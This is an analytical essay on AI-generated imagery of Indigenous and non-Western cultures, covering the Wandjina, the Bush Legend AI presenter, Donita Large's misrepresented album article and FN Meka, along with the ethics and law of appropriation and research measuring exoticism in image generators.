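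Dozens of free AI tools can now produce formline designs, according to Ha-Shilth-Sa's *Nuu-chah-nulth artists speak out against AI-generated art and fashion models* (2026). The newspaper, which serves the Nuu-chah-nulth peoples of Vancouver Island, interviewed two sisters who draw in formline. Koyah Morgan-Banke called the AI designs "formline vomit" and said few people realise how much effort and culture go into real ones. She wants artists to be compensated when AI replicates their work. Her older sister Bayja, an illustrator, said AI takes jobs from an already small pool and that it should be illegal not to disclose its use. Canada's national AI strategy, published in June 2026, includes work on watermarks for AI-generated content, which would partly address disclosure but not compensation.

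Neither sister accused an AI tool of taking a family's crest, but a tool could easily do so. Someone who asks for a "formline killer whale" might get a figure close to one family's crest, or a blend of several. They would have no way to tell, while an artist from the coast would at least know there was someone to ask.

In the Pacific, people have objected to AI versions of specific artworks. The Coconet's *The Cost of "Just Playing with AI"* reports that someone ran a picture by the Tongan artist Lucid Luca through an AI tool and reposted the result, which had lighter skin and softer features. It went viral before it was removed. The same thing happened to Gillian Dueñas, a Chamoru artist from Micronesia, who said it "severed me from my own storytelling". Both artists may have a copyright claim, since an identifiable original exists. But the Pacific artists and technologists in the article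 also want to protect motifs such as the Tongan *kupesi*, which copyright does not cover. They regard these motifs as genealogy handed down from ancestors, and they object to generic "Pacific looking" art as well as to copies.

The lines of a Māori facial tattoo can directly record the wearer's descent, so a generator that puts one on an invented face is making up a family history or copying somebody's. The clan markings on the people in stock images raise a similar problem. Other tattoos are restricted by sex. In 2013 Nike withdrew women's leggings with a pattern taken from the *pe'a*, a Samoan tattoo for men. HopgoodGanim's *Best practice guidance for using Indigenous artwork* (2025) uses the episode to warn businesses about damage to their reputation, a risk that an anonymous Facebook page doesn't face.

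### How can an imitation wrong anyone?

Whoever made the Facebook picture did not take an object from Mowanjum or copy an artist's work. The custodians can still paint Wandjina exactly as before, so it is fair to ask what they have lost.

Copying a restricted design sometimes causes ordinary harm. *Cultural Appropriation and the Intimacy of Groups*, by Nguyen and Strohl, cites the philosopher Elizabeth Coleman's argument that some images in Aboriginal paintings work like heraldic devices or official stamps. A stamp is useless once anybody can apply it, so uncontrolled copying damages the group that relies on it. This argument also seems right for family crests, but it is weaker for the Facebook picture, which was a very poor counterfeit. Nobody has shown that the custodians lost money or authority because of the picture. Philosophers have therefore looked for a wrong that does not depend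 on proving harm.

The Canadian philosopher James Young mostly defends appropriation. In *Cultural Appropriation and the Arts* (2008), he argues that artistic borrowing, even from Indigenous cultures, is often unobjectionable. He makes an exception for some cases of profound offence, which strikes at people's moral sensibilities and is more than annoyance or distaste. As Nguyen and Strohl summarise his view, if a culture's members widely agree that an act is profoundly offensive, that gives us a reason to think it wrong. That reason is decisive unless other considerations, such as freedom of expression, outweigh it.

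The Facebook picture does badly on this test. Burgu's reaction matches what the custodians had been telling galleries, councils and courts for years, which is good evidence of wide agreement. There is also little to say in the picture's defence. The Perth artist was at least trying to express something, whereas whoever wrote the caption passed off a generated picture as ancient art. The pages that posted it could have told their followers about real Wandjina instead.

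But offence seems to depend too much on who happens to notice. If nobody at Mowanjum had seen the post, nobody would have been offended, but it would have been just as false and unauthorised. People also take deep offence at things that wrong no one, such as interfaith marriage. Gutmann (2026), in *‘Cultural Appropriation’*, accepts that outsiders' use of a tradition can feel like an attack, and asks when there are plausible reasons for that feeling that others can understand. The custodians have such reasons, because the picture misrepresents a being they are responsible for and nobody asked them. Their offence adds little to those reasons once they have given them.

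Erich Hatala Matthes argues that cultural appropriation is wrong when it worsens or expresses one group's oppression of another. In *Cultural Appropriation Without Cultural Essentialism?* (2016), he draws on work about epistemic injustice, which includes giving people less credibility than they deserve because of who they are. Misrepresentation does more damage when a dominant group's version of a culture gets more attention than the members' own. *Telling the Stories of Others* (2022) builds on his account and describes misrepresentation as perhaps the most common worry that minorities have about outsiders who portray them.

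This account fits the Facebook case well. The Mowanjum peoples have been forced to move several times since 1950, and some of their artists now have to travel a long way to collect ochre from their own country. Pages with no connection to them then showed a large audience a fabricated image of their creator, and archaeologists and two news agencies had to correct the record. Unlike Young's account, this one applies even if no custodian saw the post.

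It does not explain the custodians' actual rule as well, because that rule applies to everybody. The Darug people, on whose land the Katoomba sculpture stood, are not allowed to paint Wandjina either, and they were ashamed that someone had done so there. A Darug painter who broke the rule would not be exploiting a position of dominance. In a post about the rapper Nicki Minaj's use of Asian stereotypes, Matthes points out that members of an oppressed group can still be criticized for appropriation. That is surely right, but oppression still does not seem to be the reason a Darug painter should not paint Wandjina.

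Nguyen and Strohl offer an explanation based on intimacy that covers the Darug painter. Nguyen and his spouse, for example, have pet names for each other, and they can decide whether their friends may use them without having to prove that it would do any damage. Nguyen and Strohl argue that large groups also have practices that create a sense of common identity, and that members can ask outsiders to stay out of these. They call such a request an appropriation claim. Ignoring one can be a breach of intimacy, as reading someone's love letters would be.

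A group's request gives outsiders a real reason to refrain, but that reason can be outweighed. Nguyen and Strohl think that a non-Catholic tourist should not take Communion after the priest has asked non-Catholics to refrain, but that a comedian may be justified in mocking the ceremony. Oppression adds weight to a group's request but is not the source of that weight. They think this explains why people object to borrowing hairstyles and rituals but rarely to borrowing farming methods, even those an oppressed group invented.

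Painting Wandjina clearly binds a group together. In a 2010 statement that appears in Localista's *Mowanjum Art and Culture Centre*, Umbagai and Burgu wrote, "Our culture IS the Wandjina." So Burgu's objection should be taken seriously even without evidence of lost sales or psychological injury.

The first difficulty is that a group can claim only what is distinctive to it. Nguyen and Strohl say that if a couple's private dance were just the Electric Slide, the couple would have no say over who else performed it. A tall thin figure on a cliff is very generic rock art, and posts that placed the same picture in India did not mention the Wandjina. The second difficulty comes from Dodd (2021), who argues against Nguyen and Strohl in *Style Appropriation, Intimacy, and Expressiveness* that a group can be mistaken about whether anyone has breached its intimacy. Someone could use this point to argue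 that Mowanjum has a complaint about a false caption but not about appropriation. The false caption is not minor, though, because it used the name of a sacred being to make a dull picture interesting.

The other difficulty is that the comparison with intimacy makes an obligation sound like a preference about privacy. A couple may publish their love letters if they like, but the elders say that the Wandjina gave them this law, along with duties they are not free to give up. Nguyen and Strohl could answer that they are only explaining what reasons outsiders have, and that outsiders can have those reasons without sharing the elders' beliefs. Carnegy-Arbuthnott rejects the intimacy account and argues that oppressed groups can have claims of ownership over their culture, which is closer to how the custodians describe their position.

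### Borrowing, disagreement and change

Critics of the concept of cultural appropriation point out that artists have always borrowed. Young's examples include Picasso's use of African carving and Goethe's use of the Persian poet Hafiz. Malik (2017), in *Cultural appropriation and secular blasphemy*, writes that "nobody owns a culture", and doubts that "gated cultures" would do anything for social justice. Gutmann goes further, calling the concept "inconsistent, misleading and harmful" and the accusations a form of private censorship. Borrowing also goes in both directions. Walsh and Lopes (2012), in *Objects of Appropriation*, discuss First Nations artists who borrow elements of the dominant culture and use them productively.

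These are good arguments against a general ban on borrowing, but the Mowanjum artists have not asked for one. They exhibit and sell Wandjina paintings to outsiders, and ask outsiders not to make their own. Picasso also did not present his paintings as African carvings. Gutmann wants to keep several of the specific charges that people group under appropriation, and he examines misrepresentation and exploitation among the features that might make an act wrong. He could condemn the Facebook picture as a misrepresentation without calling it appropriation. He and the custodians would still disagree about an AI Wandjina that was accurate and honestly labelled.

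Tenodi made this objection on free speech grounds after she lost in court. Everard replied that freedom of expression has limits, as with defamation. The court's decision was also narrow. It concerned a sculpture on a particular street and did not forbid anyone to make or own one.

The objection that communities disagree is harder to answer. On the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), John Danaher worries that critics of appropriation treat cultures as sealed units and give certain people an unwarranted authority to speak for everyone in them. Nguyen and Strohl share part of this worry. In 2015 the Museum of Fine Arts in Boston invited visitors to try on kimonos provided by a Japanese broadcaster. A small multi-ethnic group protested, and the museum stopped letting visitors try them on. Japanese counter-protesters then came in kimonos to defend the event. If outsiders always defer to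 whoever objects, the strictest members of a group can decide for the rest.

Waiting for unanimous permission would have the same effect, because most cultures have no procedure for giving it. Nguyen and Strohl propose a looser standard: a group has more or less decided when a considerable number of members say the same thing and few dissent. The Wandjina's custodians easily meet this standard, because although they are three peoples with separate land councils, they have backed the same position for years through an art centre and a law and culture organisation. Formline does not meet it, because many nations share the style and no body can license or forbid its use. An individual crest, however, belongs to a family or clan that outsiders can ask for permission.

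Strict ownership might also keep a tradition from changing, and the history of Wandjina art gives this concern some support. Watti Karrarrwarra, a Wunambal elder who emerged as an artist in the 1970s, was among the first to depict the Wandjina as art, according to Wanderland's *"Wandjina", by Watti Karrarrwarra*. Other elders had been very reluctant because they feared what might follow from representing such powerful beings. If a law had enforced their caution then, the canvases that now bring income to Mowanjum might not exist.

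But the tradition did change under the custodians' control. Karrarrwarra's uncle taught him to paint Wandjina. Mowanjum artists have since worked in acrylics and etching, and Petrina Bedford and others have adapted old techniques for carving boab nuts and pearl shell to make woodblock prints. These changes were possible under exclusive control because the custodians restricted who could paint but were willing to reconsider how they painted. A statute that fixed today's rules in detail would be riskier than one that let the custodians keep deciding, including whether a Worrorra artist may use an image generator.

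## Bush Legend, an invented Aboriginal wildlife presenter

In December 2025 an AI-generated Aboriginal man called Jarren began presenting short videos about Australian animals on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. He wore khaki in some videos and ochre body paint and jewellery in others, and stood on red dirt close to crocodiles and venomous snakes. He said "mate" and "crikey" like the late television presenter Steve Irwin, over didgeridoo music that was sometimes mixed with techno. By mid-January his accounts, under the name Bush Legend, had about 206,000 followers: 92,000 on Facebook, 89,000 on Instagram and 25,000 on TikTok.

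Jarren was an AI character. Te Ao Māori News' *No Mob, No Country* (2026), a report that first appeared on Australia's National Indigenous Television (NITV), identified his creator as Keagan Mason, who lives in New Zealand. Mason had previously run a satirical channel called Nec Minnit News, which, according to Guenzler's *Social media accounts featuring AI-generated Indigenous host slammed as 'digital Blackface'* (2026), used AI-generated Māori presenters to deliver made-up stories.

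Early reports called Mason a South African. Te Ao Māori News' *Man behind ‘digital blackface’ controversy revealed as living in NZ* (2026) placed him in Hawke's Bay and reported that he told the New Zealand Herald he is a New Zealander and has lived in the country for over 30 years. No report has found any link between him and an Aboriginal community.

### Did viewers know?

Mason also told the Herald that he had always clearly labelled his content. 9News' *Jarren is hailed the 'Indigenous Steve Irwin'* quotes the accounts' description as saying that the page "uses AI-generated visuals to share wildlife stories". But Tamika Worrell, a Gamilaroi senior lecturer in critical Indigenous studies at Macquarie University, pointed out in an essay republished as Live Science's *Indigenous TikTok star 'Bush Legend' is actually AI-generated* that people scrolling through videos rarely open the profile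 of whoever posted them. She found an AI watermark or a caption mentioning AI on only some of the videos.

Guenzler found no AI labels on the Facebook and Instagram videos. He also confirmed that filters on the pages automatically deleted comments about the videos being AI-generated. This is hard to reconcile with Mason's statement. A creator might filter comments to keep out abuse, but these filters removed the easiest way for viewers to warn each other that the videos were AI-generated.

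Many viewers seem to have taken Jarren for a real person. One wrote, "He's a natural." Another told him he had Irwin's energy and a voice that was great to listen to, and others asked about how close he was to the animals. Nobody has measured what share of the audience believed he was real, and some admirers may have known he wasn't and not cared.

As criticism grew, Mason answered it through the character. In one video, Jarren says that he is "not here to represent any culture or group" and is not asking anyone for money. The Daily Mail story *Indigenous wildlife 'expert' goes viral over his videos on Australian native animals* (2026) dates the video to 10 January. Earlier videos had promoted a subscription at $2.99 a month, and the Herald reported in February that Mason was charging $3.49.

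Under guidance that would seem to cover these videos, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, may require a label on photorealistic video made with AI and may penalise users who leave it off. Guenzler thinks the videos looked realistic enough to get past Meta's automated checks. There is no report of Meta or TikTok removing the accounts or penalising Mason. The names of the Facebook and Instagram pages were changed to Mason's own in January, and the accounts were still running in mid-February. It is unclear what happened to them later.

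The platforms did act in a different case a month later. TikTok banned about 20 accounts that used sexualised AI-generated Black women to promote explicit content without disclosing the use of AI, according to OECD's *TikTok and Instagram Ban Accounts for Unlabeled, Exploitative AI-Generated Black Female Avatars* (2026). Firstpost's *TikTok bans accounts using AI-manipulated videos of social media users* reports that some of the avatars were made from videos of a real creator, Riya. Someone had given her much darker skin and revealing clothes but kept her backdrop. Unlike Bush Legend, those accounts had an identifiable victim and linked to adult sites, which may be why the platforms left Bush Legend alone.

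### From minstrel shows to Jarren

Critics called Bush Legend "digital blackface". In blackface, white performers darkened their skin to play caricatures of Black people, especially in American minstrel shows. Joshua Green coined "digital blackface" in 2006 for technology that lets non-Black people assume Black identities. Lauwerends (2026) explains in *Building a Culture of (Digital) Safety* that people later extended the term to using pictures and clips of Black people to express one's own reactions. Green's original meaning fits Jarren better, since Mason was operating a whole persona. Worrell writes "AI Blakface", using a spelling of "Black" that many Aboriginal people prefer for themselves.

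The earlier cases in Australia were about designs, whereas here Mason mainly borrowed a person's standing. Worrell told the Herald that the character and the yidaki (a Yolŋu name for the didgeridoo) were together an attempt to create cultural authority. Many Aboriginal communities have protocols about who may speak for Country, meaning the land and waters that a people belongs to and looks after. Terri Janke told 9News that the accounts went against those protocols. A real presenter's relatives and elders could correct his mistakes, but Jarren has no surname, family or people, so only Mason is in a position to correct him.

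Mason says that Bush Legend is about wildlife and that he never presented it as Indigenous storytelling. His defence has some merit. Novelists and animators often invent characters from other cultures, and if everyone who made an AI presenter had to share its ethnicity, there would probably be fewer Aboriginal faces on screen. Worrell would still object to a Jarren who wore only khaki and talked about redback spiders, but that character would be harder to object to.

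But Mason did not make that character. The Torres Strait Islander musician Kee'ahn asked why Mason needed the likeness of Aboriginal people and the yidaki if these were just animal stories. Mason could have presented the videos himself. Damian Duffy, a non-Indigenous nature guide who criticised the accounts, has 1.4 million followers. The ochre is the hardest part to defend, because body designs can be restricted, as the Wandjina is. Guenzler's report calls Jarren's paint "random". If that is right, the paint is a misrepresentation even if it breaks no clan's rules.

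### Comfortable content

Worrell also objects that such a character lets non-Indigenous people enjoy content that is "more palatable" than dealing with actual Indigenous people. Koori Curriculum, an Aboriginal education business, makes a similar complaint about cultural flattening and the "palatable" Aboriginal. Jarren is friendly, belongs to no particular people, and can't disagree with his followers about land or politics unless Mason has him do so.

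Worrell's best evidence is that some comments she read praised Jarren while denigrating all other Indigenous people. Indigenous people who read such remarks have reason to be hurt by them, while Mason has little.

The same abuse puts real presenters at a disadvantage, because a generated presenter doesn't have to read the comments or decide whether to quit. The *SBS & NITV submission to Inquiry into racism, hate and violence* (2026) reports that negative comments on NITV's Facebook and Instagram pages, including ordinary disagreement, rose by almost 300 percent between January 2024 and April 2026. NITV pays outside moderators to shield its mostly First Nations staff, and talented people have left the industry because of racism.

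Janke told NITV that the accounts take space from real First Nations voices, and that she would rather see real Indigenous rangers. Reconciliation SA, a South Australian organisation, argues that Aboriginal creators already have less access to funding, equipment and networks, and now have to compete with invented people designed for mass appeal. Indigenous Australians have also long made political demands for control over how they are portrayed. A royal commission on Aboriginal deaths in custody found in 1991 that inaccurate media portrayals affected public opinion and policy, and NITV began in 2007 after 25 years of campaigning.

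Jarren probably took some attention from real presenters, but nobody has shown how much. A person can follow both Jarren and an Indigenous ranger, and someone who liked Jarren might go looking for one. Many of his viewers might otherwise have watched a different kind of video. Displacement is easier to see when a client chooses one person for a job, because a brand that uses a generated Indigenous woman does not hire a real one for that job. Koyah Morgan-Banke, one of the formline artists mentioned above, also works as a model, and she told Ha-Shilth-Sa that she competes with computer-generated models for bookings.

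### What a label would fix

If Mason had put a large "AI-generated" label on every video and left the comments alone, he would have avoided most of the deception. Viewers would have known that the man did not exist, and those who wanted a real Aboriginal presenter could have looked elsewhere.

It would also have weakened his claim to be teaching people about animals. According to Duffy, the animals and Jarren's encounters with them were generated too. A generated snake may not look or move like a real one. Guenzler points to a video of a thylacine, an extinct Australian marsupial, whose skeleton had bones where the ear flaps should be. Duffy worried that viewers would copy Jarren and approach venomous animals. Tiahni Adamson of Bush Heritage Australia, a conservation charity, told 9News that misinformation can make animals seem more or less dangerous than they are. Jarren's spoken facts may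 have been accurate, though nobody seems to have checked them systematically. But a voice-over on real footage would have taught the same facts without the visual errors.

Labels do much less to address the other complaints. A labelled Jarren would still wear paint that no community had approved, and Mason would still collect the subscriptions. Worrell thinks the money should go to the communities whose likeness the content uses. But Jarren doesn't come from any one community, so it is unclear who should receive the money or who could have given consent. Peter-Lucas Jones, who runs the Māori media company Te Hiku Media, told the Herald that non-Indigenous people who develop such content must engage with Indigenous people. Mason could have done this by approaching one ranger group about the animals on its own Country. He has said he is open to collaboration.

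Meta's own AI characters on Instagram had already provided something close to a test of labels. They included "Liv", whom Meta presented as a Black woman, and "Brian". PetaPixel's *Meta Purges AI-Generated Facebook and Instagram Accounts Amid Backlash* (2025) shows that both profiles carried the words "AI managed by Meta". Meta deleted them in January 2025 after a backlash that was partly about the identities they claimed. Fortune (2025) reports that one character generated a reply stating that its engineers did not share its race and gender, and that it "perpetuates harm". That reply is no better evidence than ChatGPT's account of its own rules. People also disliked AI users in general, but the label clearly did not settle the objections about race.

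The argument continues over products that are openly artificial. In November 2026, critics used the term "digital blackface" for Emma, a lifelike avatar with the appearance and mannerisms of a Black woman (Hill, 2026, *Critics Call Nuance Labs' AI Avatar 'Emma' Digital Blackface*). Its maker, Nuance Labs, describes its product as AI. The critics already knew that Emma was artificial, so a label would not have given them new information.

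### Donita Large's album

On 10 February 2026 a news site published an article about *The Ancestors*, a new album by Donita Large, a Cree singer-songwriter from Saddle Lake First Nation who lives in Edmonton, Canada. The headline named Large, but the picture below it showed an AI-generated Indigenous woman instead of Large. The woman had long black hair, beaded earrings and noticeably darker skin than the singer's. A second, transparent woman stood behind her in a beaded headpiece, with light around her head that suggested a headdress.

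Native News Online (2026) published Large's statement without naming the outlet responsible. She objected that the outlet had presented a false image as fact, and that it showed "what Indigenous people 'should' look like". She called the headpiece a Hollywood-style costume. She was dealing with distress instead of celebrating her album. The outlet had not added a label or correction when Native News Online wrote about the case. In March, the Australian newspaper that had reported on Bush Legend covered her complaint in *Cree artist Donita Large condemns use of AI image in news story* (Guenzler, 2026), and omitted the picture out of respect for her.

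Unlike Jarren, the AI-generated woman stood in for a real person, the musician Donita Large. Large can say exactly what was false and can consent or refuse on her own behalf, so nobody has to work out who speaks for the Cree. The outlet could also correct the error easily, by replacing the image with a photograph of her and publishing a correction. A label saying "AI-generated, not Donita Large" would have prevented confusion about her face, but readers would still have seen a stereotype instead of her portrait. A real photograph would have avoided both problems, and Large, who was promoting an album, would presumably have been glad to supply one.

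### FN Meka

The best-known earlier case was FN Meka, a virtual rapper with green braids and a partly robotic body who had more than ten million followers on TikTok. Factory New, a company whose founders were not Black, created him. The founders said that software analysed popular songs and suggested lyrics and melodies, while a human performed the vocals. Capitol Records signed the character in August 2022 and dropped him about ten days later.

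The activist group Industry Blackout wrote to Capitol, objecting to racial stereotypes, mannerisms taken from Black artists and a racial slur in the lyrics. An older Instagram post showed a police officer beating FN Meka in prison. Critics said that people with no experience of police violence were using it to decorate a product. Capitol apologised to the Black community and admitted that it had not asked enough questions about equity and the creative process.

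A Black rapper, Kyle the Hooligan, then said that he had supplied the character's original voice, and that Factory New had promised him a share in the project but stopped contacting him and never paid him. If so, this was a more ordinary kind of exploitation than the publicity about an AI rapper suggested. It was also easier to put right than the use of a style that thousands of Black artists had built, because he was one person with an alleged agreement.

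FN Meka was obviously not real, even without a label saying so. Pressure on Capitol worked because the company had a reputation to protect and many Black artists to keep. Mason has no record company that could drop him, and the platforms he uses said nothing.

### Which laws apply

No court seems to have ruled on any of these characters or pictures, so the table gives likely answers under general legal principles.

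| Type of rule | Bush Legend | Donita Large | FN Meka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defamation | No claim, because Jarren is nobody | Possible but difficult | No claim for Black artists in general |
| Personality rights | No claim unless Jarren closely resembles a real man | Uncertain, because the article was news | Mainly for an artist whom the character clearly imitated |
| Consumer law | The most promising route | Of little use unless the picture helped to sell something | Weak, because the character was openly virtual |
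| AI-labelling rules | Meta's own rules appear to apply | No general duty under Canadian law at the time | Would have changed little |

Janke told 9News that people who make such content should think about defamation. In countries with English-style law, a claimant generally has to show that the publication identifies them and damages their reputation. Aboriginal people as a whole are too big a group to sue over Jarren. Large can show that she was identified, since her name was on the article. Showing damage to her reputation would be awkward, because she would have to argue that people think less of her after seeing a darker-skinned woman in a headpiece, when her complaint is that the woman is a stereotype and is not her.

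Personality rights let people object when someone exploits their name or likeness, usually for profit. Canadian courts recognise such a claim but allow for news reporting. The claim is also an awkward fit for Large's case, because the outlet used her name but not her face. A closer match might be a claim for publicity that puts a person in a false light, which an Ontario court accepted in 2019. It does not require damage to reputation, but the falsehood must be highly offensive and the publisher must have known about it or been reckless. Large lives in Alberta, where the courts may not follow Ontario.

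Jarren could give rise to a personality claim only if he resembled a real person. Nobody has identified such a person, and Australia has no general personality right in any case. Corey Tutt, a Kamilaroi man who founded the science education charity DeadlyScience, warned NITV about AI images that resemble people who have died. He described the technology as searching for a likeness and recreating it. Image generators don't normally work like that, but they can reproduce faces from their training data. Many Aboriginal communities restrict pictures of the dead, so an accidental resemblance could cause distress.

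Consumer law looks like a more promising way to challenge Bush Legend because Mason sold subscriptions. Australia and New Zealand prohibit misleading conduct in trade, and courts consider the overall impression on ordinary viewers. A disclosure in the profile might not be enough to correct videos that look like footage of a real man, especially if filters delete comments pointing out that he isn't real. In Australia, anyone can ask a court for an injunction under this law, so a critic would not have to prove a personal loss. But Mason could comply by adding clear labels and still keep the character and the income.

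Labelling rules have the same limit, and in early 2026 most of them were the platforms' own. Meta can enforce its guidance against Mason, but an Aboriginal viewer cannot force it to. In April 2026, two months after the article about Large, a Canadian parliamentary committee recommended that AI content carry labels (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI content should be labelled*), but a recommendation does not bind a news site.

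Australia's planned law on Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property may eventually cover body paint and music like those in the videos. Even then, a community would probably have to show that the designs were its own to make a claim. Designs that an AI generator made up from those of many peoples might not belong to any of them.

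## Tests of how image generators depict non-Western and Indigenous cultures

A few requests to ChatGPT or Midjourney can show that image generators misrepresent cultures, but not how often or which part of the system is responsible. To find out, researchers change one part of a prompt at a time and compare the resulting pictures. They usually compare countries because a nationality is easy to put in a prompt, so there is much less evidence about Indigenous peoples.

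Later researchers built on two studies that involved members of the cultures depicted. In 2023 Rida Qadri and colleagues examined image generators with people from South Asia. They found, among other things, that the generators showed Muslims in Pakistan only as women in headscarves and men in prayer caps. In 2024 Sourojit Ghosh, Pranav Narayanan Venkit and colleagues asked Indian users about pictures from Stable Diffusion. They introduced the term "exoticism" for when a generator exaggerates a few features of a culture, often making the images less accurate, and keeps doing so whatever else the prompt specifies. For example, a picture of a Mexican man in a sombrero is a stereotype, but it becomes exoticism if he still wears the sombrero when the prompt has him playing soccer.

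### Feathers instead of caps

Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators*, tested whether the problem extends beyond India. Between March and May 2025, they gave the 2023 model Stable Diffusion XL prompts such as "Person from Libya getting groceries". The prompts covered 13 countries in Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Pacific, plus the United States, Britain and Australia. They also made some pictures with DALL·E 3 through ChatGPT for comparison.

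To measure exoticism they used CLIP, an AI model that converts a picture into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar pictures. The similarity of two lists $a$ and $b$ is

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

which is close to 1 when the pictures are nearly alike. The researchers compared, for example, pictures of an Egyptian cooking with pictures from the prompt "Person from Egypt" alone. If the clothes and setting change to suit the activity, the similarity should be low.

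The average was 0.40 for the United States, Britain and Australia, and 0.74 for the other 13 countries. Papua New Guinea had the highest average, 0.88. Its people appeared shirtless and in face paint whether they were cooking, flying or buying groceries. Egyptians wore the *nemes*, the striped headcloth of the pharaohs, on aeroplanes. Americans and Britons instead wore polo shirts for golf and aprons for cooking.

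This gap is large, but the pictures themselves are better evidence than the averages. The score measures only how much the pictures resemble each other, not whether they are wrong, and the paper gives its sample as 25 images per prompt in the main text but two in the appendix.

Ghosh and colleagues then added the word "Indigenous" to prompts about Americans and Australians. The images of Indigenous people showed feathered headgear, ornaments and "tribal" clothing in every activity. When the prompt specified caps, Americans wore baseball caps, but Indigenous Americans still wore feathers. Australians socialised in an apartment, while Indigenous Australians sat on the ground outdoors. Images of Parliament showed Americans with chairs in an official chamber and Indigenous Americans gathered around a fire.

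The request for an Indigenous person might explain why the generator adds feathers when the prompt does not mention clothing, since a woman in a suit at a desk would not look Indigenous to most viewers. It does not explain the pictures with caps, where the user had specified what should be on the person's head, or why the members of Parliament were shown without chairs.

The researchers, who all grew up in India, judged these pictures themselves and acknowledge that they cannot identify details specific to particular Indigenous peoples. They could tell that the feathers remained, but not whether any Indigenous group wears them that way. "Indigenous Australian" also covers many distinct peoples, so no single costume could be right for all of them.

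Their findings about minorities in India were better supported. The generated images showed a Brahmin, from the most privileged caste, inside a temple, but a Dalit, from the group the caste system treats as untouchable, outside. Some Hindu temples have excluded Dalits, so the images repeated a form of discrimination that India has outlawed. A Muslim surgeon wore a religious skullcap in the operating theatre, while a Hindu surgeon wore a scrub cap. People from India's north-east were often dressed in red. The researchers did not know why, but suggested that red might be common in the region's traditional clothing.

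### Jogging in traditional dress

Alsudais (2025), in *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, covered far more countries in less depth. The study used two models, DALL·E 3 and Google's newer Gemini 3 Pro Preview, to generate pictures of people of 206 nationalities cooking, drinking coffee, jogging, playing soccer or working on a laptop. Each model made one picture for each nationality and activity, for a total of 2,060. The study counted clothing as traditional if it looked traditional for the country or its region. In the jogging and soccer pictures, it counted clothing as impractical if it was unsuitable for the sport.

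| Group of pictures | Share with traditional dress |
|---|---|
| All pictures | 28.4% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 70.4% |
| South Asia | 65.0% |
| Low-income countries | 53.3% |
| Lower-middle-income countries | 41.6% |

Clothing was more closely related to region than to income. Cramér's V, which measures association on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.43 for region and 0.28 for income.

These figures are hard to interpret because Alsudais had no data on how people really dress to compare them with. Many men in the Gulf states wear a long robe to a café, so some of the pictures may be accurate. The impractical clothing is better evidence of inaccuracy, since few people play soccer in a robe or a suit. It appeared in 15.9 percent of the sports pictures, most often in those for the Middle East and North Africa.

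### Judges from eight countries

Unlike these two studies, *Back to the Communities* (Kiden, Peter and colleagues, 2025) asked people from the countries concerned what they thought of the pictures. The researchers had planned to build a standard test from a long list of cultural elements, but workshop participants persuaded them not to. Cultural experts warned that no universal test could work, because the judges need to know the culture and the picture's purpose.

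The researchers had people from Ireland, Kazakhstan, Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan, South Korea, Switzerland and Uganda judge AI-generated pictures of their own countries. Google's Gemini web app produced three pictures for each of 13 prompts per country, 312 in all, on subjects such as breakfast, a typical family and a birthday party. Members of the research team and 16 outside evaluators rated how realistic the pictures were, noted stereotypes and demeaning content, recorded how they felt, and then discussed the results in national groups.

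The judges found stereotypes in nearly 75 percent of the pictures, and considered about half of those demeaning. Ugandan judges called 60 percent of their pictures demeaning. Many showed rural poverty even when the prompt named Kampala, the capital, and one evaluator objected that a house "does not have to be a grass-thatched hut in 2025". Swiss judges found stereotypes in every one of their pictures but considered none demeaning, explaining that Switzerland promotes the same idealised image to attract tourists.

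Stereotyped pictures can therefore embarrass one country while advertising another. Uganda's evaluators worried that the pictures would put visitors off. Switzerland has a good deal of control over how foreigners see it and Uganda has less, which fits Matthes's argument about whose version of a culture gets attention.

People from the same country often disagreed. Kiden and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Pakistan's group averaged 0.53, South Korea's 0.01 and Nigeria's −0.06. In the Nigerian group, two men saw nothing demeaning in a picture that offended the only woman, who was the only member still living in Nigeria. In the Korean group, only the youngest participant objected to pictures that she felt reinforced her country's harsh beauty standards. Irish evaluators laughed at pictures of relatives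 gazing adoringly at pints of Guinness, though those living abroad minded them more than those living in Ireland.

Even people from the culture depicted can miss errors in an image. A German-speaking Swiss evaluator noticed that a supposedly Swiss person was wearing Bavarian lederhosen, but the French-speaking Swiss did not.

The percentages are rough because each country had only two or three outside evaluators. All the prompts were in English. The Gemini app also seemed to reuse parts of recent pictures, so the three pictures for each prompt may have been more alike than three separate attempts would be. But the disagreements among evaluators are useful evidence, because they show how risky it is for a developer to ask only one person from a culture whether a picture is acceptable.

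### Captions and defaults

Distortion can enter at several points between the training data and the finished picture, starting with the captions. In *Culture-TRIP*, Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2025) counted how often the names of 200 cultural items from eight countries appeared in the captions of a filtered version of the public dataset behind Stable Diffusion 2. "Thanksgiving" appeared in 1,375,806 captions. "Hangari", a Korean earthenware jar, appeared in 49, and the name of a German clip for holding rolled meat together did not appear at all. Foreign words would be rare in any case because the captions are in English, but many people also write their prompts in English.

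Who made the training images also matters. In a workshop run by Kiden and colleagues, one participant thought the generated pictures of African children looked "regimented", like photographs from aid organisations. Mexican evaluators blamed Pixar's film *Coco* for Day of the Dead decorations in pictures that had nothing to do with the holiday. These are informed guesses, since outsiders cannot inspect Gemini's training data.

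Image generators have to fill in details that the prompt leaves out. When asked for a "standard breakfast", Gemini almost always produced an American one of bacon and eggs. Most workshop participants found this problematic, but some accepted that an ambiguous prompt needs a default, as long as it isn't always a Western one. Naming a country in the prompt mostly replaces one default with another. For example, a prompt for a "person from Egypt" produces a pharaoh.

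### What prompt revision adds

Automatic prompt rewriting can distort a picture further. Alsudais examined the rewrites OpenAI's system produced for DALL·E 3. The word "traditional" appeared in 88 percent of the rewrites about couples cooking and 1 percent of those about working from home. Across all activities, it appeared in 50.3 percent of the rewrites used for pictures showing traditional dress and 16.6 percent of the others.

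The subject of the prompt may partly explain this apparent effect. A rewrite about cooking can use "traditional" to describe the food, and cooking pictures had the most traditional clothing anyway. Giving the same image generator both versions of a prompt and comparing the pictures would settle the matter.

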